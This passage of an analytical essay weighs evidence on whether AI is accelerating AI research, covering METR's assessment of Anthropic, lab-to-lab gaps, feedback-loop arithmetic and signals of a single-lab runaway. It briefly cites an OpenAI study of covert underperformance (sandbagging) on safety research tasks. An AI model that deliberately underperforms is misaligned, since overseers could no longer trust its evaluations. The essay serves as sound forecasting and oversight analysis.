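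| Lab | Model | Date | Months after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | – |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 |
| Alibaba | QwQ | 28 November 2024 | 2.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 3.2 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 19 February 2025 | 5.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 |
| Mistral | Magistral | 10 June 2025 | 8.9 |
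| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 18.8 |

Five labs followed within six months. When Anthropic released its model, Willison (2025) noted in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that Mistral and Meta's Llama were the only big model families still without a reasoning model. The early versions were serious efforts. DeepSeek (2024) reported that its preview matched o1-preview on two sets of mathematics problems. In January 2025 it released the full R1 model with open weights and a paper on its training, so later imitators no longer had to guess the method.

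Release dates are an imperfect measure of how long imitation takes. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, although it released its own reasoning model more than five months after that announcement. If the rumour is true, most of Anthropic's delay came after it understood the idea. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its rivals were further behind than the table suggests. Some of them may also have been working on similar methods already. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it used for R1, seven months before o1 appeared.

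Copying from limited information can also give a worse result. Working from only an outline of the design, a small academic team built its own version of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Epoch AI calculates that the copy took less than seven months and scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original. OpenAI's rivals also copied its reasoning models quickly, but they seldom passed OpenAI on Epoch's index over the next year and a half.

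### Rising together without copying

Labs could stay close even if no ideas passed between them. Suppose two labs work in isolation, and each quadruples its chips and triples the efficiency of its software every year, so that its effective computing power grows twelvefold. If one lab has half as many chips as the other, it will reach each level of capability about three months later, as long as these growth rates continue.

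Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) offer evidence in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that chips matter this much. They collected scores on one broad test for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, then estimated how much of each score came from computing power, from methods the whole field shared and from methods particular to one company. Computing power accounted for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The computing power used for frontier models grew about 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in method had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computing power. Because scores rise with the logarithm of computing power, its growth contributed about four times as much as the shared improvements did.

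Their data end just as reinforcement learning was becoming a large part of training, and their highest-scoring model, GPT-4.5, doesn't reason the way o1 does. They estimate computing power from a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, which wouldn't capture long reinforcement learning runs well. The result is therefore good evidence about the labs in 2023 and 2024 but weaker evidence about them today.

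xAI is an awkward case for anyone who thinks chips are enough. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) put the model's training at ten times the computing power of earlier leading models, yet by June 2026 xAI's best model was 12 points behind OpenAI's on Epoch's index. xAI could also read the same papers and recruit from the same pool of people. Common inputs and shared ideas make it easier for a lab to keep up, but they don't guarantee that it will.

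Chinese labs, by contrast, are closer to the frontier than their chips would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In the isolated-labs example, a lab with a tenth of the chips would be 11 months behind, and probably more, because it would also struggle to improve its software as quickly. The best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The best-equipped Chinese labs have more chips than MiniMax and Zhipu, which explains part of the difference, and copying from American models (distillation) probably explains another part. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate that several other factors matter at least as much as distillation, including innovation by Chinese scientists, hacking, and leaks by insiders (Toner 2026).

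### What happens when progress speeds up

Each of these routes takes time, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. The table shows how many points a leader would gain on Epoch's index during each delay. The six-month delay is an embargo that DeepMind has placed on some of its strategically sensitive papers, and the three-month delay is Epoch AI's rough figure for how long a new training run takes.

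| What the follower waits for | Delay | At 15 points a year | At 150 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known idea | 2 weeks | 0.6 | 6 |
| A new training run | 3 months | 4 | 38 |
| A paper under embargo | 6 months | 8 | 75 |
| Rebuilding a lab, as Meta did | 14 months | 18 | 175 |

If the frontier advanced 150 points a year, what followers learned from published papers and newly hired researchers would be long out of date. Even a follower that learned every secret on the day it was discovered would fall far behind if it needed a three-month training run to use each one.

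Some people think ideas would leak fast enough to matter anyway. In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that anyone who wanted the labs' secrets could "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows". A major insight may take only a few sentences to explain, and people could pass it on just as quickly if research sped up. If the trailing lab also had good AI researchers, they might turn a rumour into working code within hours. The lab could then add some improvements to an existing model without a new large training run.

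This argument works best if progress depends on a few big ideas. In Hanson's example of twenty insights that each double a system's power, an indiscreet employee could give one away over dinner. Such insights would be the most valuable to keep secret, but also the easiest to leak. If AI researchers instead made thousands of small changes a week, no employee could remember them, and some might be too complicated for anyone to explain, so a rival would need to steal the code itself.

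Labs could also do much more to prevent leaks. RAND concludes that practical steps can substantially reduce the risk, though it agrees that ideas are harder to protect than a model's weights, because people carry them in their heads and can reveal them in conversation or on a visible screen. It thinks most frontier labs may already have some of the basic steps in place. Secrecy also has drawbacks. The founder of Zeki Data observed that DeepMind became less able to keep its researchers around the time it tightened its publication rules. If the rules drove some of them to rivals, DeepMind reduced leaks through papers but caused others through departures. As Bostrom argued, departures would matter less once AI did most of the research.

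Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues that AI companies have few technical secrets to leak, because open-weight models aren't far behind despite less computing power and worse data. This evidence is weakened by two things: some open models may have caught up by training on closed ones, and open models trail by eight to ten months on private tests. If the paper's claim is right, the leading labs are close mainly because of their common inputs, and tightening security at the labs would change little.

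Shared inputs would probably outlast the other influences, because equally equipped labs can stay the same number of months apart without each other's help. But no lab could buy many more chips within a few weeks, so the lab with the most chips when the takeoff began would keep that advantage.

Shared staff, data suppliers and ideas could keep a takeoff shared among labs if it lasted two years or more. In a six-month takeoff, staff moves and papers would help followers little, and they would depend on leaks of important ideas and the chips they already had. In a takeoff of a few weeks, even a short lag could be decisive.

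Shared staff, data suppliers and ideas also make it harder to tell whether a self-improvement loop has begun, though the earlier spillover examples showed that they could hide only a moderate loop for long. They support the earlier guess of a 70% chance that labs would stay close in the early part of a shared acceleration, rather than the critic's 20%. The critic's argument gets stronger as the acceleration continues, so the 70% guess shouldn't be applied to a takeoff that is already several times faster than today's progress.

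## Is AI already speeding up AI research while the labs stay close?

The argument from close scores relies on outside evidence to judge whether AI is speeding up research inside a lab. METR, an outside evaluator, has now studied Anthropic from within. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Yet Anthropic's rivals were close to it for most of the year in question.

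### What METR found at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

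Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are ones that a computer program or a language model can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

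| METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement from all the evidence | About 2 |

The interval around 1.9 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to make an assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks varies, and changing that assumption puts the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone therefore can't rule out that Anthropic had barely sped up.

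METR's confidence rests largely on other evidence, most of which outsiders can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. If that's true, Anthropic knows useful things that its rivals don't, and advances are not spreading freely between labs.

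Readers therefore have to take a good deal on trust. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed their work. It also said Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how Anthropic's compute was divided between capabilities and safety. METR doesn't seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

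Mowshowitz also points out that someone who saw only the released models could describe a single jump at Mythos Preview, with ordinary progress before and after. A lasting change of pace is more likely once the unreleased models are counted.

### What the 1.4 means for comparing labs

The 1.4 seems to be another estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, not the whole industry's, on a scale fitted to everyone's models. Adding OpenAI's and Google's models changes the estimated difficulty of each benchmark, which changes Anthropic's scores.

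METR offered two possible reasons for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's own index may have understated the company's earlier progress, which would make its later progress look faster. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Rivals' inflated scores would then make the benchmarks look easier than they are, and Claude would get too little credit for doing well on them.

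These explanations have opposite implications for how close the labs are. If Anthropic understated its earlier progress, it has sped up only moderately, and shared scales compare it fairly with its rivals. If it tunes its models less, it may really have doubled its pace, and shared scales don't fully show where it stands relative to other labs.

Epoch's public index allows a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose from 130 in June 2024 to about 144 in August 2025, and then to 161 in June 2026. Its rate of gain therefore rose from 12 points a year to 20, an acceleration of 1.7. An error of two points in each gain could put the true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 2.2, so the result is consistent with both 1.4 and 1.9. Starting from 12 points a year, an acceleration of 1.4 would bring Anthropic to 17 and one of 1.9 would bring it to 23, compared with the roughly 14 points a year that OpenAI has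 been gaining.

### Was AI the cause?

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR "confidently" ruled out faster growth in training compute. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but it called this judgement very uncertain and thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

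Anthropic's employees disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. The frontier's speedup in 2024 came from OpenAI, which began improving about twice as fast around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic kept its old pace until late 2025, then sped up by a similar factor. Each lab therefore sped up once, rather than the frontier speeding up twice. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. Epoch AI, which found in April 2026 that three of four measures of capability had accelerated,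 also attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

Judging by public evidence, reinforcement learning is a strong alternative explanation, although Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about eight months before its pace changed. METR had access to internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Both explanations could be partly right if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI assistance has since become the main reason it continues.

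### What Anthropic told the public

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2, according to Brinsa. The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

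METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". It agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets its threshold for dramatic acceleration if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met both conditions.

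Anthropic said in its first filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November that it had done so. It based the second statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore weaker than an admission that AI has already doubled Anthropic's pace, though METR thinks it probably has.

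### Why employees report much larger gains

Anthropic employees report speed-ups far above 2x. The code figure and the March survey come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the October polls come from Brinsa.

| Measure | When | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | April–June 2026 | 8 |
| Research staff's estimate of their own output, in a survey | March 2026 | 4 |
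| Staff's estimate of their own speed, in informal polls | October 2026 | 12 |
| METR's estimate of the pace of model improvement | October 2026 | About 2 |

These numbers could all be correct, because a lab's progress depends on more than its staff. Cotra works out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the pace of progress. Some progress comes from training compute, whose growth hasn't sped up, so progress from better methods must more than double. If each originally supplied half the progress, the contribution from better methods has to triple.

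Researchers also need compute to test their methods. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so tripling output with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of roughly 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as a lab uses up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on about 10. That is close to the 12 from the polls, but the match is weak evidence because staff surveys are unreliable and Cotra assumes for the calculation that AI caused the doubling.

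In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a lot since, but people may still misjudge the effect. In a METR survey from May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The two figures can differ because someone who can make a chart in a tenth of the time may make ten charts but need only two.

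Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a true fourfold productivity gain very unlikely. By its definition, Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having employees who worked without it but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Few respondents to the March survey are likely to have had such a strict test in mind. Anthropic expects the true figure for March to be somewhat lower than 4.

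Bad surveys can support either side of this question. METR had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which the company used as evidence that its models could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Controlled experiments have become hard to run. When METR tried to repeat its study in late 2025, some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he left out problems that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. This removes the tasks AI helps with most, so the experiment probably underestimates the speedup from AI.

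Counting lines of code is more obviously flawed, because more code doesn't always mean more useful work. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, and half the extra jobs weren't worth doing, an eightfold increase in code could mean only a two- or threefold increase in useful work. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of its productivity gain. These measures make it very likely that AI is helping, but they are a poor guide to how much it helps.

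### Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's experience illustrates that the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up AI research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but the lab had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment in the organisation.

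In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because if ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need more help from AI each year just to keep its old pace. AI could then be responsible for much of the progress without any acceleration. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to work since October, but a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index.

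OpenAI seems to want automated research badly. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, reportedly said that the company ranks automated research above making models that sell, according to a post quoted in the introduction to Naam's essay on the intelligence explosion. Its published results are more modest. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as capabilities research. This measures what the model can do, not how much faster OpenAI's researchers work with it.

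*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimates that AI had made research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at both OpenAI and Anthropic. This is one outsider's judgement, but if it is roughly right, AI was speeding up both labs equally, which would do little to widen any gap between them.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

In September 2026, six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He argues that real research is much harder for AI than benchmarks are, and that large gains on AI measures bring sharply diminishing returns in practice. He also thinks keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so labs may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He still expects very fast progress by the standards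 of other technologies, and says better data could change his mind.

To compare his estimate with METR's, let the strength of the loop be Burtsev's reproduction number, so that the loop sustains itself at 1. At 0.5, an improvement leads to another half as large, then one a quarter as large, and the total comes to twice the original. In general, below a strength of 1:

pace with the loop = pace without the loop / (1 − strength)

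| Strength of the loop | Pace, relative to no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

Naam's estimate implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, so AI should be speeding up progress by no more than about a quarter. If Anthropic has doubled its pace and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times what it was, which requires a strength of about 0.44. That is more than twice Naam's upper figure but less than half of what a self-sustaining loop needs. If Anthropic's pace is actually only 1.4 times what it was, and AI supplies the same share of the increase, the strength is about 0.24, just above Naam's range.

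These conversions assume that the loop has had time to take full effect. Anthropic has relied heavily on AI for research only recently, so the loop could be stronger than they suggest. METR's finding also weakens Naam's claim that there are no signs of acceleration, at least at one lab. Public evidence supported his claim better, because Epoch's frontier had risen in a straight line from late 2024 until mid-2026.

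Cotra replies to sceptics that the strength of AI's speedup won't stay fixed, because better AI speeds up researchers further, which brings still better AI. Cotra says that naively extrapolating this process leads to superintelligence within a year. The mechanism is plausible, but one year of faster progress is too short a record to show whether AI's contribution is growing faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

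### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to building AI, but he doesn't expect a fast takeoff. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that recursive self-improvement needs a closed, self-amplifying loop that loses no efficiency as it runs. He expects such losses to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

Some of the losses arise because AI agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers combine many ideas without making anything else worse. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance. He also recalls that automated machine learning caused excitement when he was a doctoral student but never changed his job.

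Other losses come from coordination. A researcher can get a lot done with three or four agents working at once, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from speeding up only part of a process. If AI makes half of a researcher's work ten times as fast, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast, and even if AI did that half instantly, the job would go only twice as fast. People must also decide which projects get expensive compute, and he doesn't expect them to let AI allocate billions of dollars' worth.

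Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic says Claude is already very good at that cycle. In one test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

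Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic asked Claude models to suggest the next step at 129 points where a researcher had gone off course. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for an earlier model. But at 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgement is improving, but these results give little reason to think it can replace a good researcher's.

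Anthropic also concedes part of Lambert's point, acknowledging that reviewing AI-written code has become a bottleneck for its staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR nevertheless found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked for the losses Lambert describes.

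His forecast of roughly linear progress has held up well so far. nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's record as one straight line followed by another about twice as steep, although the data are sparse. In an explosion, the line would instead keep getting steeper.

### Faster and still level

Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI by June 2026 because its progress sped up. In August 2025 it was nearly six points behind on Epoch's index, and at its old pace of 12 points a year it would have been about seven points behind by June. The tie in June is therefore not evidence that no lab was accelerating.

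A lab that doubles its pace also pulls ahead slowly once it has caught up. If Anthropic now gains 23 points a year to OpenAI's 14, it will lead by 4.5 points after six months, which is about the largest gap that errors in the two scores could hide. If it gains 17 points a year, it will lead by only 1.5. If spillovers closed the gap as quickly as in the earlier example, Anthropic's lead would settle at 3 points at the faster rate or 1 point at the slower, and might never be visible in public scores. Close scores are still good evidence against one lab improving ten times as fast as the others, but a doubling is much too small for them to rule out.

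The doubling doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, either. A steady loop with a strength of 0.5 would double a lab's pace and then hold it there. Even taken at face value, the polls of Anthropic's staff fall short of showing a self-sustaining loop. Their estimates of AI's benefit tripled between March and October, from 4 to 12. If Anthropic was improving by 20 points a year, it gained about 12 points in that time. At Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 15% a point, its research input would have had to grow more than fivefold. This is only a rough check, because the polls used different questions and are very loose evidence.

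The extent to which AI speeds up AI research may not stay at its October 2026 level. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life" that suggested to them it could do so soon.

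## Which observations would tell the takeoff hypotheses apart?

Rival labs' close scores make a runaway at one lab unlikely, and METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace suggests that AI already speeds up research in at least one lab. Neither result shows whether the speed-up can sustain itself or will spread to other labs. The table lists other signals that could help tell the hypotheses apart, and what each hypothesis predicts for the next year or so.

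| Signal | Weak feedback | Late threshold | Shared acceleration | Single-lab runaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress that compute and staff don't explain | Steady, or rises once | Steady, or rises once | Keeps rising at several labs | Keeps rising at one lab |
| Capability gap on private tests | Stable | Stable for now | Grows | Grows fast |
| Time lag on private tests | Stable | Stable for now | Stable or shrinks | Grows, but more slowly |
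| Leader's next gains | No larger than rivals' | No larger for now | Large at every lab | Larger than rivals', repeatedly |
| Internal models' lead over released ones | A few points | A few points for now | Grows at several labs | Grows at one lab |
| Share of compute kept for research | Follows customer demand | Follows demand for now | Rises at several labs | Rises at one lab |
| Research results that AI produces | Gains level off | Small until AI can direct research | Large at several labs | Large at one lab |

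Weak feedback and a late threshold look alike in nearly every row because, under both, no lab has a strong feedback loop yet. Most of these signals can therefore show whether strong feedback has begun, and at how many labs, but not whether it will begin later.

### Progress that compute and staff don't explain

A lab can speed up by buying chips or hiring people, so an analyst has to account for both before attributing a speedup to AI. METR was confident that training compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, but Denain and Wu point out in an analysis for Epoch AI that labs also use compute to run experiments, generate data and train models they never release.

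Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that counting this research compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. A lab whose AI makes its researchers faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

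Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive and the lab also quadruples their compute. Progress becomes four times as fast, but without the extra compute it would be only 2.1 times as fast. Measured in doublings, labour supplied 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion.

This matters for takeoff because a lab can't keep quadrupling its research compute whenever its AI improves. If much of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra chips, it should fade once the company can't get them fast enough. The effects of better AI and extra chips are hard to separate completely, though, since better AI may be why the company bought the chips.

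A single very large model can also look like an acceleration. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, suggesting it was about five times larger. If its training compute rose by the same factor, a lab that normally quadruples training compute each year would have made 14 months of its usual increase in one step. Its next models would then fall back towards the old trend. Todd suggested checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend.

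Even with all the figures, the subtraction would be rough. Epoch AI calls existing estimates of software progress "incredibly uncertain" and says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change them almost tenfold. Some new methods work better in larger training runs, so their benefits depend on compute too. Epoch also suspects that most software progress comes from better data. If so, a lab that spent more on data could seem to have faster researchers.

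On current evidence, progress at Anthropic has probably accelerated, and AI accounts for somewhere between a modest part and most of the acceleration. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. Only the labs and the evaluators they let in can properly subtract the other causes to find AI's share.

### What a real doubling would do to the odds

After the earlier update on clustering, weak feedback and a late threshold each had a probability of 33%, shared acceleration had 29% and a single-lab runaway had 4%. Now suppose someone establishes that progress at a leading lab has doubled and that compute and staff don't explain it. The probabilities of this observation under each hypothesis are again illustrative guesses.

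Weak feedback gets 0.2 because a loop that can't sustain itself can double a lab's pace only if it is much stronger than Naam estimated. A late threshold gets 0.4 because AI approaching the threshold should already be a great help. Shared acceleration and a single-lab runaway both get 0.8 because strong feedback would usually be visible by the time anyone looked.

Multiplying the starting probabilities by these figures gives 0.067, 0.133, 0.233 and 0.033. They add up to 0.467, and dividing by that total gives the second row of this table:

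| | Weak feedback | Late threshold | Shared acceleration | Single-lab runaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 33% | 33% | 29% | 4% |
| The doubling is certain | 14% | 29% | 50% | 7% |
| A fallible evaluator reports it | 24% | 31% | 39% | 6% |
| There was no such doubling | 50% | 38% | 11% | 2% |

If the doubling is certain, the chance that strong feedback is already under way somewhere rises from 33% to 57%. But nobody outside Anthropic can be certain of it, so the third row assumes that an evaluator would report an unexplained doubling 90% of the time if there was one and 30% of the time if there wasn't. Such a report would raise the chance only to 45%. If later evidence showed that extra compute explained the whole acceleration, the last row would apply and the chance would fall to about one in eight.

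A sceptic could accept the doubling and still think the figures of 0.2 and 0.4 are too low, because a feedback loop only halfway to sustaining itself would double a lab's pace. Raising both figures to 0.5 gives probabilities of 28% each for weak feedback and a late threshold, 39% for shared acceleration and 6% for a runaway. So how much we can learn from a doubling depends heavily on how common such halfway loops are, and there is almost no evidence about that.

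The chance of a runaway was 12% after allowing for weak tests and delayed releases. If we were certain of a doubling, that chance would rise to 19%, but the odds between a runaway and a shared acceleration wouldn't change, because both make a doubling equally likely. To tell those two apart, we have to compare labs with one another.

### The gap and the lag, side by side

Suppose a follower is three months behind a leader and both gain 15 points a year on Epoch's index. The leader then doubles its pace. The follower might double its own pace three months later, when it reaches the same level, or it might carry on as before. Six months after the leader sped up, and ignoring spillovers, the figures would be:

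| | Gap in points | Months since the leader had the follower's score | Months the follower needs to reach the leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab sped up | 3.75 | 3 | 3 |
| Both sped up | 7.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the leader sped up | 11.25 | 4.5 | 9 |

The gap grows whether both labs speed up or only the leader does, so a growing gap alone can't show that one lab is running away. The usual backward-looking lag, in the third column, is also a poor guide, because it rises by only six weeks when the leader speeds up alone. A tripled gap is much stronger evidence of a runaway if the follower is still improving at its old rate.

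Private tests are best for this. The study that found open models eight to ten months behind on such tests used a method that would work equally well for OpenAI and Anthropic. The two labs were level in June on Epoch's index, but it mixes public and private tests.

Test owners such as Epoch and METR can make these comparisons without a lab's help, but only for models they can use. If the leader holds its models back for longer than before, the gap between public models will shrink while the real gap grows. Testers also need to score the follower with a fixed budget for each task, because a lab may seem to have caught up when it has only let its model spend ten times as much on every question.

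### Does the leader gain more than its rivals?

Naam observed that nobody had shown a lead turning into faster progress. To test whether a lead has this effect, an analyst would choose a scale and a set of rivals, name the current leader, and later compare how much each lab has gained. If a runaway is under way, the leader should gain more than its rivals in that period and again in the next.

Fixing the list of rival labs in advance prevents researchers from choosing the "leading labs" after seeing the scores. If xAI was on the list at the start, it stays on the list when it falls behind.

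Scores on Epoch's index are evidence against a runaway up to mid-2026. OpenAI led Anthropic by nearly six points in August 2025, but by June 2026 it had gained about 11 points while Anthropic had gained about 17. Anthropic's faster gains don't meet the test for a runaway either, because it wasn't leading and some of them may have come from catching up. Todd raised the same possibility when Mythos Preview appeared.

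Anthropic's position on Arena's coding index makes it the natural choice of leader for a test starting in November 2026. Suppose it improves by 23 points a year and OpenAI by 14. After six months, Anthropic will have gained 4.5 points more than OpenAI. Comparing the two gains involves four scores, and if each is typically off by 1.5 points, the difference is typically off by 3. A 4.5-point difference would be suggestive but could easily be luck, while the 9-point difference after a full year would be hard to dismiss. A lab improving ten times as fast as OpenAI would be easy to detect, because it would gain 63 points more in six months.

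Luck also biases the test against the leader. If two labs are equal and each score has an error of 1.5 points, the lab that happens to score higher will appear 1.7 points ahead on average. That lead tends to vanish on a fresh test, so the supposed leader will seem to have gained less. Choosing the leader on one set of tests and measuring the gains on another would remove this bias.

A leader with more chips, better recruiting or more revenue could pass the test with no help from AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes an industry prediction that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" once models help build their successors. Passing the test twice would fit that prediction, but only gains that remain after accounting for the effects of compute and staff would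 show that the models were the cause.

One version of the test uses sales figures, so it needs no access to models. When Todd wrote, OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. He asked whether Anthropic would keep growing that fast after catching up or slow to OpenAI's rate. Revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, but it also depends on prices, marketing and whether a company has enough chips to serve its customers.

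### What labs keep for themselves

An evaluator could run a lab's best internal model and its best released model through the same private test on the same day. The gap in points would depend on both the lab's speed of progress and the released model's age. A 15-week wait before release would produce a gap of 4 points at the ordinary pace, but 43 at 150 points a year. A gap that grows only because the lab waits longer to release is weak evidence about takeoff, so the evaluator should report the released model's age along with the gap.

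The public knows little about this distance between internal and released models beyond staff members' description of unreleased models as "far more powerful". METR saw scores for unreleased models at Anthropic, so it knows at least part of the answer for that lab. Impressive results from inside a lab don't show how large the distance is, because they may come from using a model on a huge scale. For example, Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A fair comparison would give the internal and released models the same amount of compute.

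How a lab divides its compute between research and customers could be an earlier signal. If an hour of chip time is worth more to the lab for research than customers will pay for it, the lab has a reason to serve fewer customers. One lab would do this in a runaway, and several would in a shared acceleration.

Outsiders can estimate a lab's total compute better than they can estimate how the lab divides it. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch is less sure about Anthropic, which had much less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. To study how labs divide their compute, Denain and Wu looked at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), whose share listings produced new evidence on research spending.

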